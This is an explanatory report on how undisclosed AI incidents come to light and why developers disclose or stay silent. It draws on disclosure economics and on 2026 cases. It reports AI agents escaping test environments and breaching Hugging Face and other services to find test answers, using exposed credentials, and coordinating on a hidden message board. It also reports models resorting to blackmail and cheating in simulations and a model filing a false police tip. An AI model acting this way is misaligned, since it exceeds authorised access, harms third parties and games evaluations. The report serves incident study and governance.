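# How undisclosed AI incidents come to light, and what outside shocks do to disclosure

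## What an undisclosed AI incident is

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or crosses a boundary its operator set. It is undisclosed until the public knows of it, even if the developer, a victim or a government office already does. Developers hold most of the evidence because they run most of the tests and keep the transcripts, which are records of a model's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs in a single run. Everyone else depends on what developers choose to publish or on the facts getting out some other way.

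In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers published accounts of incidents that were weeks or months old. On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described intrusions into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had found all three by reviewing its own transcripts. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by AI agents between July and October. The article's writer, an executive at the security firm Mitiga, has counted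 over 80.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. A hazard is a condition, such as a misconfigured test environment, that can lead to an incident. Anthropic's July cases involved a hazard and an incident. An entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s public monitor of AI events, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), traces the unauthorised access (the incident) to faulty test environments (the hazard). An earlier entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), describes simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail and cheating under pressure. Nobody was harmed in the real world, but in the terms used here the finding is a hazard because the same disposition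 could lead to an incident in a deployed system.

Official and academic definitions vary, mostly over whether harm must actually happen. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The OECD counts an event only if it leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in much the same way and leaves out near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm as well. California's SB 53 mostly requires harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, defines an incident as an event "that becomes public", which, read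 literally, excludes undisclosed incidents.

The broad definition at the top of this section makes incidents harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In October 2026, for example, the US State Department said that Anthropic's models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on its website, and one could defend counting these as one incident, 20, or something in between. The narrow definitions have a worse drawback, because they exclude events that crossed a line but happened to hurt nobody, and so nobody gets to ask why those events stayed hidden.

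### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers who train and test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The others were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). All three write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because a recent executive order tells federal offices to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

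The central term is the control incident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, one occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit limits the operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that an event can be a control incident even if it affects no one outside the developer.

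A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates with an AI system. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into someone else's server. The developer then has a control incident and the server's owner has a cybersecurity incident. But the agencies also give examples that involve no hacking, such as an AI system messaging outsiders, making payments or moving physical machinery without authorisation. Security teams who watch for intruders may well miss these. NIST seems to recognise this problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to update the agency's general incident guidance, with one part for cybersecurity and possibly another for misuse and malfunction, since a technically secure system can still do harm.

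The word "uninstructed" narrows the definition. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar calls this a blind spot, and for the victim it is one, because the damage is the same either way. Hoefer defends the distinction, arguing that an agent under attack and an agent that strays unprompted are different failures. That seems right for anyone trying to fix the cause. But a developer has to investigate before it knows which kind of event it has, and it must also judge what counts as "significant".

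### From the event to the public

An incident becomes public in six steps: occurrence, detection, classification, internal escalation, notification and disclosure. The process can stop at any of them.

When an AI incident occurs, whether anyone can find it later depends on whether it leaves a usable record. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a May 2026 NIST workshop that investigators struggle to reproduce incidents because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. If nobody stored the transcript, there may be no evidence left.

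Detection means that somebody notices an incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers monitor deployed systems in layers, with fast automated filters on inputs and outputs, slower analysis of whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These layers still miss a lot. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A deliberate search can also miss incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for its July review, but according to SecurityWeek it overlooked a separate batch, which it found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. That batch contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026.

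The next step is to classify the event. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* reported that in July Anthropic attributed its three intrusions to infrastructure and operational errors and denied that they were alignment failures (failures of the model to behave as its makers intend). By September the company had changed its view and saw two behavioural failings in the incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. These were recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified the model's actions. The classification affects the response, because network engineers can close a case about a wrong setting, while a case about a model's conduct calls for tests of other models. Anthropic ran two newer models through a simulation of one incident. They took harmful actions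 substantially less often than the original model, but still at rates the company called concerning.

Internal escalation, in which the people who found the event report it to those who can decide to tell outsiders, is the hardest step to observe from outside. Sidhu and colleagues note that large numbers of alerts force staff to triage, and that signs of one incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner firms and downstream developers. If an event looks minor to the first person who reads about it, that person may not pass it on. The three agencies recommend severity scores, drills and channels for inbound reports, all of which make escalation depend less on that person's first impression.

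Notification requires the developer to work out whom the event affected and tell them, or to tell an authority. Contracts do not always specify who must warn whom, and participants in the NIST workshop wanted stronger terms on this. Public disclosure comes last and is optional for many events. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise sharing details with the public as early as feasible, "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developer.

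The links do not always occur in this order. Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, and the recipient of a private notice can publish it first.

### Unnoticed, withheld and partly disclosed

An unnoticed incident is one the developer itself does not know about. Anthropic's three July cases were unnoticed until the company searched for them. The remedies are better logs, better monitors, retrospective reviews of old transcripts, and an address where outsiders can report what they see. A duty to report does little here, because a company cannot report what it has not found. It might even do harm if it applies only to incidents the company knows about, because the easiest way to comply would then be not to look for them.

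A withheld incident is one that somebody at the developer knows about and has not passed on. More monitoring doesn't help with these incidents, but changing the consequences of staying silent or speaking up can. Ways to do this include legal deadlines, safe harbours (rules that spare those who report some of the penalties), protection for employees who speak, and investigators with the power to demand records. Outsiders can't easily tell how common withholding is, because successful withholding leaves no public trace. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert cited by Reuters suspects leading companies have had other incidents that remain "undetected or undisclosed". That phrase covers both incidents that developers don't know about and incidents that they have withheld.

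An incident is partly disclosed when only some outsiders know of it, or when the public account leaves out important facts. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published more unintended actions by its models, some of them on the websites of federal, state and local agencies. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the company briefed the White House and notified each agency, but named none of the outside parties because some had asked it not to. A State Department spokesman supplied the figure of 20 visa applications. Anthropic had already looked for incidents and told those affected, so better monitoring or a duty to notify would have added little. The useful remedies are a standard for what a public account must contain, such as the reporting template Sidhu and colleagues propose, and a rule on when a private notice should become public.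 Some of the omissions may be reasonable, since some affected parties asked not to be named.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company failed to notice an incident or withheld it, because published delays tend to be measured from the event. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a Medicare portal, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Neither figure shows how long the company knew about the breach before disclosing it. If most of the delay came before the company noticed, the remedy would be better detection, but if most came afterward, it would be a disclosure deadline.

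### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In one case from Anthropic's October batch, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved killing through a Philadelphia Police Department website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's job was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached the unit that vets tips.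 The police therefore had the message from the first night but had no reason to think an AI had written it.

Detection took 72 days. Anthropic began its transcript review on 23 July, five days after the tip, but started with cybersecurity tests, in which internet access is meant to be off. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the company explained that it later extended the search to tests with deliberate internet access, and looked for severe incidents before lesser ones. Anthropic credited this review with most of the cases in the October batch. If the tip was among them, both choices would have delayed its discovery. Searching for the worst cases first is sensible, but it means that less severe ones are found later.

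Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and took nine days to classify it, escalate it and notify the police, which it did on 7 October. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a weak source, attributes to Anthropic a footnote that dates the notice to 8 October, when a technical review was completed. The police say they met the company on 8 October, which may explain the discrepancy. The police went public on 9 October, before Anthropic published its own report.

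They complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect the false tip and tell the city about it, which they called "unacceptable"; Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* prints the complaint in full. Anthropic said the cases in the batch had "minimal real-world impact". It also said, in a passage PJ Media takes from CBS News, that the model appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. According to the police, the company stopped the automated test when it found the tip and added a validation step for future tests.

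The complaint combines two delays, one in detecting the incident and one in reporting it. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the incident, and the other nine passed before it notified the police. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have saved eight days, while a monitor that caught the form on the night of the tip would have saved about ten weeks. The nine days still matter, because a tip that had got past the spam filter could have been wasting detectives' time throughout them.

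The tip may or may not have been a control incident under the agencies' definition. The instructions had left a gap, so the answer depends on how the word "implicit" in that definition is read, and on whether one form that ended up as spam is "significant". The tip probably does not count under the OECD's definition, which is based on harm.

### Who can know

Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single actor can see every sign of harm. Knowledge of an incident can sit with any of five parties:

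- The developer, which holds the transcripts but has to search them.
- An outside tester, meaning an organisation other than the developer that builds or runs evaluations of its models. It knows its own test environment, including faults in it that the developer may have missed.
- The victim, which sees the effect on its own systems, often without knowing that an AI system was the cause.
- An employee of the developer, who may know of an event that managers have decided to keep quiet or have never heard about.
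- An authority, which knows what others report to it and what it can compel them to hand over, and which may keep both from the public.

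## Why a developer discloses or stays silent

The developer usually holds the transcripts, so many AI incidents become public only if the developer discloses them. Economists have studied choices like this since the early 1980s, usually with a seller who knows more than buyers about a product, or a manager who knows more than investors about a company. They use models to work out when a firm will reveal bad news it could keep to itself.

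### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If he stays silent, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have said that there were at least three. By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller can predict these conclusions, so he states the true number even when it is low. This holds even for a monopolist, who has no honest competitors to expose him.

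Economists call this result unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. The others average 2.9, so an employer will treat any silent student as a 2.9, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing their grade. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, which gives the next group a reason to reveal theirs, and so on down to the lowest grade.

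If AI developers behaved like this, the one with the cleanest record would publish all its incidents, the next cleanest would follow to avoid being judged with the rest, and people would assume the worst of any developer that published nothing. That hasn't happened, so at least one of the result's assumptions must be false.

Grossman assumes that the firm's statements are truthful, cost nothing to make, and can be checked afterwards by anyone for free. Buyers must also think hard about the seller's motives. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman holds back is unfavourable. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer must, in effect, be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which nobody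 outside an AI company can do for its incidents.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. A developer with dozens of incidents might be in a similar position. If readers will look at only five, the developer can describe the five mildest without saying anything false.

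### When disclosure is costly

Smith describes a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost, c. A firm's value is the rating outsiders would give it if they knew everything the firm knows. Values range from 0 to 1, and all are equally likely. A developer with a serious incident has a value near 0. Smith notes that the rating doesn't have to be a share price, so the outsiders could be customers, recruits or regulators.

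Suppose that all firms below some threshold T stay silent. Their average value is T/2, so outsiders rate a silent firm at T/2. A firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking, which gets it T minus the cost, and silence, which gets it T/2:

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If disclosure costs 0.1, firms worth less than 0.2 stay silent and outsiders rate them at 0.1. A firm worth 0.15 would raise its rating by only 0.05 if it disclosed, which is less than the cost. If the cost reaches 0.5, no firm discloses.

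For an AI developer, the cost of disclosure might include staff time, lawsuits, official inquiries and revealing details that help competitors. Smith mentions the common criticism that the model should let this cost depend on the firm's value. With AI incidents it probably does, because a worse incident brings more legal trouble. That would make developers even less likely to disclose the worst incidents voluntarily. Safe harbours are meant to lower this cost.

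But a firm that stays silent because of the cost still draws suspicion. Outsiders in this model know that every firm has information, so they correctly infer that a silent one has something bad to report. A silent AI developer often draws less suspicion, because it may have nothing to report or may not have checked.

### When outsiders don't know whether there is news

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers hold back information, even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings, because investors can't be sure the managers have any. A manager who has no information can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has none.

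Because firms' values are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, we can calculate exactly which firms stay silent. Let p be the probability that a firm is informed, meaning that it knows its own value. An AI developer is informed if it has searched its records and understands what it found. Uninformed firms always stay silent, and informed firms stay silent if their value is below a threshold x*.

Out of all firms, then, a share of 1 − p is silent because it knows nothing, and these firms have an average value of 1/2. A further share of p·x* is silent because it has bad news, and these have an average value of x*/2. Outsiders can't tell the groups apart, so they rate every silent firm at the weighted average:

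rating of silence = [(1 − p)·½ + p·x*·(x*/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x*]

The firm at the threshold is indifferent, so this rating must equal x*. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

p·x*² + 2(1 − p)·x* − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution simplifies to:

x* = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If p is 0.36, the square root of 1 − p is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. An informed firm with a value of 0.4 therefore says nothing, because outsiders who hear nothing rate it at 0.44. If p is 0.96, the square root is 0.2 and the threshold falls to about 0.17. The same firm, still with a value of 0.4, now discloses.

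The formula also gives the chance that a silent firm is hiding something, which is 1 − √(1 − p).

| Probability that a firm is informed (p) | Informed firms stay silent below | Share of all firms that are withholding | Chance that a silent firm is withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.44 | 16% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 16% | 80% |

In the third column, the total amount of withholding rises until p reaches 0.75, then falls. As p rises, each informed firm becomes more willing to speak, but there are also more informed firms with something to hide. If AI developers go from rarely to sometimes searching their transcripts, they could keep quiet about more incidents they know of, even though more incidents would become public.

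As a rule of thumb, Smith suggests that if a firm clearly has the information, the cost of disclosure is the likelier reason for its silence, and if outsiders can't tell whether it does, Dye's explanation may apply. AI developers can move from one situation to the other. Before July 2026, for example, an outsider could reasonably have doubted that OpenAI knew of any intrusion by its own models. Once OpenAI had confirmed the Hugging Face breach, outsiders knew it had information, so any details it left out needed another explanation.

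### How a rival's incident changes the choice

Suppose one developer discloses that its agents broke out of a test environment. Outsiders will assume that other developers with similar tests have now checked their own records. In Dye's model, this is a rise in p, the probability that a developer has news it could disclose. A rival that could previously keep quiet without attracting attention now looks as though it is hiding something, so it does better to publish if its news is only moderately bad.

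Other ways for outsiders to learn whether a firm has looked should have the same effect. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* studies investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information, but not what the information is. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news must be before the firm withholds it. By this logic, a developer that announced the dates and scope of its transcript reviews would find it harder to stay silent afterward, even if it never promised to publish the results.

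A rival's incident can also change what outsiders expect a search to have found. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya summarises a 2011 model he built with Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer. As in Dye's model, investors don't know whether a manager is informed. But the firm's news is correlated with later public news, such as news about market conditions, and the manager can disclose before or after that news arrives.

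A firm cannot take back a disclosure, so it may benefit from waiting for public news. Investors may value the silent firm more highly after good news than they would if they knew the truth, and the firm can still disclose if the news is bad. Firms therefore disclose less when they expect outside news, and in the model they may all stay silent until it arrives. Sufficiently bad news triggers immediate disclosures, which cluster because the news affects many firms at once.

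The uniform example shows why bad news has this effect. If p stays at 0.36 but a rival's incident convinces outsiders that no firm in the industry is worth more than 0.8, the threshold falls in proportion, from 0.44 to about 0.36. A firm worth 0.4 had stayed silent because outsiders valued it at 0.44. They now value it at about 0.36, so the firm can raise their estimate by disclosing its true value, even though the announcement looks like a confession.

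In the model, a firm worth 0.2 stays silent both before and after the shock, so the worst cases remain hidden unless the shock is very large. The model predicts no similar cluster of disclosures after good news. It also doesn't cover incidents that a firm discovers only because the shock made it search, since outside news in the model changes what firms disclose but not what they know. A real cluster of AI disclosures may therefore include incidents that developers had not been withholding. Anthropic, for instance, began its transcript review two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, and by its own account it had not known about the three intrusions it then reported. If so, the shock affected its search for incidents at least as much as its willingness to publish them.

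### The incentive not to look

A legal duty to disclose can discourage firms from looking for incidents, and the uniform example shows why. With p at 0.36, a firm that doesn't search gets the rating for silence, 0.44. A firm that searches can publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones, so its rating is the higher of its true value and 0.44, which averages about 0.60. Searching is therefore worth about 0.15 to the firm, which will search if it costs less than that. Under a perfectly enforced duty to disclose, only firms that haven't searched are silent, so outsiders rate silence at 0.5. A firm that searches has to publish whatever it finds, so its rating also averages 0.5. Searching no longer raises the firm's expected rating, so a firm that cares only about its rating won't search if doing so costs anything.

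The calculation leaves out other reasons developers have to search, such as wanting to fix their systems. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse the problem more fully for firms that can investigate the dangers of their products. If what firms know is fixed, a duty to disclose is better for consumers. But firms acquire more knowledge under a voluntary rule, because they can keep unfavourable findings to themselves, and this could leave society better off overall. Whether it does depends on how much searching the duty discourages and how useful the lost information would have been.

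*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), an older paper by one of the two economists, is more favourable to a duty to disclose. It finds that voluntary disclosure leads to too much searching, and that a duty to disclose is socially desirable for sellers. Buyers may need the freedom to keep quiet, or they won't bother to find out something useful. The uniform example shows how searching can be excessive, because the 0.15 that a firm gains from searching comes entirely from a better rating and nothing becomes safer. An AI developer is more like a seller than a buyer, so Shavell's paper is hard to use as an argument against requiring developers to disclose.

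*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies this. If owners know more than buyers even before investigating, a duty to disclose no longer gives the best possible outcome, and a voluntary rule does better under some conditions. AI developers seem closer to this case, because their engineers probably have some idea which tests were badly set up before anyone reads the transcripts, and might steer a search away from those tests.

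Liability rules also affect whether a firm discloses risks. An earlier version of the product-risk paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006), finds the same trade-off when firms pay only for harm caused by negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm regardless of how careful it was, firms are indifferent about revealing risks, and voluntary and mandatory disclosure rules lead to the same outcome. Buyers who can count on compensation have less reason to care how risky the product is, so the firm gains nothing by hiding the risk. This reasoning applies less well to AI incidents in which a system does something it should not but causes no damage, because there is nothing to compensate.

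The usual response to the incentive not to look is to require developers to look as well as disclose. A law can require them to monitor their agents, keep transcripts for a set period and review them on a schedule. If every firm has to search and everyone knows it, p is close to 1, and silence becomes as suspicious as it is for Grossman's apple seller. Keeping records also helps if the developer searches badly, because an investigator or a better monitoring tool can check the same transcripts later.

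This reply is sound but incomplete, because it leaves open how good the search must be. A developer could comply by running a crude filter over millions of transcripts and reading very few of the results. A useful duty would therefore have to specify which records to search and how thoroughly, and regulators would need a way to check.

### Evidence from withheld cyberattacks

Researchers can only study withheld incidents that eventually came out. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne of cyberattacks on listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld until somebody else revealed them. The retailer Target, for example, confirmed a breach only after customers and credit card companies had exposed it.

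The sample contained 276 attacks on 156 companies. Companies disclosed 143 of these and withheld 47. "Withheld" means that the company had known about the attack for at least two days when an outsider discovered it. Outsiders also found the other 86, which the researchers classed as immaterial.

When a company disclosed an attack itself, its shares fell by an average of 0.3% over three days and 0.72% over a month. When outsiders exposed an attack the company had withheld, its shares fell by an average of 1.5% and 3.56% over the same periods. The researchers conclude that companies hide the more severe attacks and disclose the milder ones, as Dye's model predicts.

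The researchers then used the model to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose. At the threshold, the loss from disclosing equals the loss investors already expect from a silent company, which is the probability that it is hiding an attack times the average damage from hidden attacks. The researchers put that average damage at 3.56%. They estimated the loss from disclosing at the threshold by doubling the 0.72% average loss from disclosed attacks, assuming that these losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold. This gives 2 × 0.72 / 3.56, or about 40%, so managers disclose only when investors think there is at least about a 40% chance that an attack has occurred.

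That number depends heavily on the method. Without the assumption that losses are evenly spread, the same share prices support a minimum of only 20%. Using the companies' own estimates of damage instead of share prices gives 69%. The larger fall after exposure may also be partly a punishment for hiding the attack, and the researchers found signs of this when they controlled for reported damage. Other measures of severity give weaker evidence that withheld attacks are worse. On an index from 0 to 10, for example, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. Companies therefore plausibly withhold worse attacks, but the evidence is less secure than the gap in share prices suggests. The data also exclude attacks that nobody ever exposed.

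The companies that withheld attacks had fewer financial analysts following them and weaker corporate governance, which fits the idea that outside scrutiny makes silence riskier. The evidence on lawsuits is less clear. The researchers think fear of litigation is probably the real reason for most silence, because lawsuits follow the disclosure of a cyberattack almost automatically. Yet they also found that companies in high-tech industries, which they treat as facing a higher risk of litigation, disclosed more often. Both could be true if being sued for concealment is worse than being sued for the attack. High-tech companies may also be better at understanding and fixing attacks, and so have less to fear from disclosing them.

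Clear legal duties seem to have increased disclosure a little. Companies incorporated in states with strict notification laws withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% elsewhere, although only 51 attacks fell in the first group. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) studied managers who traded their own company's shares before an attack became public. Managers were less likely to do this when state law clearly required them to report the attack than when disclosure was left to their discretion. Many AI reporting rules leave much to discretion, including the advice from US agencies to share details "where appropriate".

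### Where the models fit AI developers badly

Several leading AI developers are private companies. They have no daily share price that falls when they stay silent, and their investors may get information that the public doesn't. Google and Meta are listed, but their businesses are so large and varied that only a very serious AI incident would affect their share prices. The 40% estimate therefore may not apply to AI. The general prediction that suspicion encourages disclosure can still hold if customers, governments or potential employees react to silence as the stock market would.

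The models rank every firm on a single scale, but these audiences may disagree about what counts as bad news. If an AI agent breaks into a well-defended server, a regulator will probably think worse of its developer, while some investors may be impressed by what the agent can do. A developer might disclose such an incident for reasons unrelated to unravelling, or describe it differently to different audiences.

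Reputation also makes firms more forthcoming than the simple models predict. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that voluntary disclosure models can't account for how often they do. One explanation is that managers want a reputation for candour so that people will believe them later. An AI company that describes itself as careful has a lot to gain from such a reputation, particularly with employees who joined for that reason and with governments deciding how strictly to regulate it. If the company expects many incidents, hiding one could harm it more than the incident itself would have.

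Employees also matter because they can leak information. Schaefer (2022) finds that the threat of leaks can make companies more or less open. Leaks make it harder for managers to hide information, but the possibility of a leak also makes silence more convincing when nothing leaks, so managers gain more from withholding information undetected. Managers who care about the long-term share price are less exposed to the market's reaction, because they can revise their decision and disclose after a leak. A developer could likewise withhold an incident and prepare a statement in case a journalist calls.

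The models also represent legal exposure poorly. A fixed cost of disclosure is too crude for a developer that might face a lawsuit from a victim, a criminal inquiry into unauthorised access and the loss of a government contract over a single event. Penalties for silence can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must pay damages to buyers if they catch him withholding what he knew. As the damages or the chance of getting caught go up, the seller discloses less often. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive. This result depends on the money going to the people whose opinion the seller cares about. A fine paid to the state would not compensate customers, so it should be less likely to reduce disclosure.

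Finally, the models assume that a firm with good news can prove it. A developer that has searched its transcripts and found nothing can say so, but outsiders have little reason to trust that the search was complete. Anthropic's July review, which missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth intrusion, shows that even the developer may be wrong about how complete its search was. If a clean result is hard to believe, careful developers gain less from publishing one, and silence from the others looks less suspicious than it should.

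## Incidents found by victims, researchers and journalists

A developer has less control over disclosure when someone else holds evidence. Victims can publish what happened to their own systems, and researchers and journalists can publish what agents leave behind on public websites. Between July and October 2026, all three groups did so, mostly about agents run by OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face breach

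Agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July 2026 and were still active there on the Monday. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security signals, flagged the intrusion early that week. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried commercial models, but these blocked their requests because the safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying attack commands from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A victim with fewer specialists might have repaired the damage without learning that the intruder was an AI system.

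Hugging Face published this account on 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both possibilities assume that an attacker had chosen the target. Hugging Face also noted that the agents seemed to be running on software built for security research, which was closer to what had happened.

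OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Its own agents had left Hugging Face's systems four days earlier. OpenAI's August technical report describes how it found out. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account, along with the name of an OpenAI server.

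The attribution is very secure because two companies with separate records found the same credentials, account and server. Both companies were needed to make it, since Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack but could not identify the attacker, while OpenAI had the agents but did not know what they had done outside its systems. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert, but the alert came six days after the breach ended and concerned the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems. Without that later activity, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect its agents to the breach.

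OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, one day after the records matched and five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

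By then OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet, because the public already knew about the breach, the police had a report, and Hugging Face's staff knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's speed in this case is therefore weak evidence of what it would do when no victim has gone public.

### What OpenAI added later

OpenAI said in its statement of 21 July that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test of hacking ability they were taking. Some of the models' safeguards were turned off during the test. OpenAI called these findings preliminary and promised more.

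Outsiders soon asked OpenAI for more information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. On 28 July OpenAI added to its statement. It said that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that during the incident the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, with login details that the account owners had accidentally exposed online. In brackets, it mentioned that agents in other evaluations had used "a few accounts" too. OpenAI said it had found nothing else on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face breach, which does not rule out smaller incidents.

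OpenAI didn't name the four services and said it would notify their owners directly, which left the owners to decide whether to go public. But Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report in which a person familiar with the matter identified one of the services as Modal, a company that rents out computing power.

Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem in late July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious while it mapped out what it could do. His account supports OpenAI's claim that the agents were looking for test answers, and he speaks for Hugging Face, which had the most reason to doubt that claim. However, the post-mortem isn't fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to it.

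On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI revealed that its agents had coordinated through a hidden message board inside its own systems. A 37-page technical report followed on 26 August, the same day as a longer analysis of the agents' behaviour by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research (Fortune, 2026). The full account came five weeks after the outline, which seems reasonable for an investigation of this size. But OpenAI decided what to release at each stage, and only Hugging Face could check much of it.

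The August report also described earlier contact between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. On 13 May, during a training run, an agent looking for a missing file searched the Hugging Face website and used a login token that a user had left exposed online. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a project on the site. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July breach.

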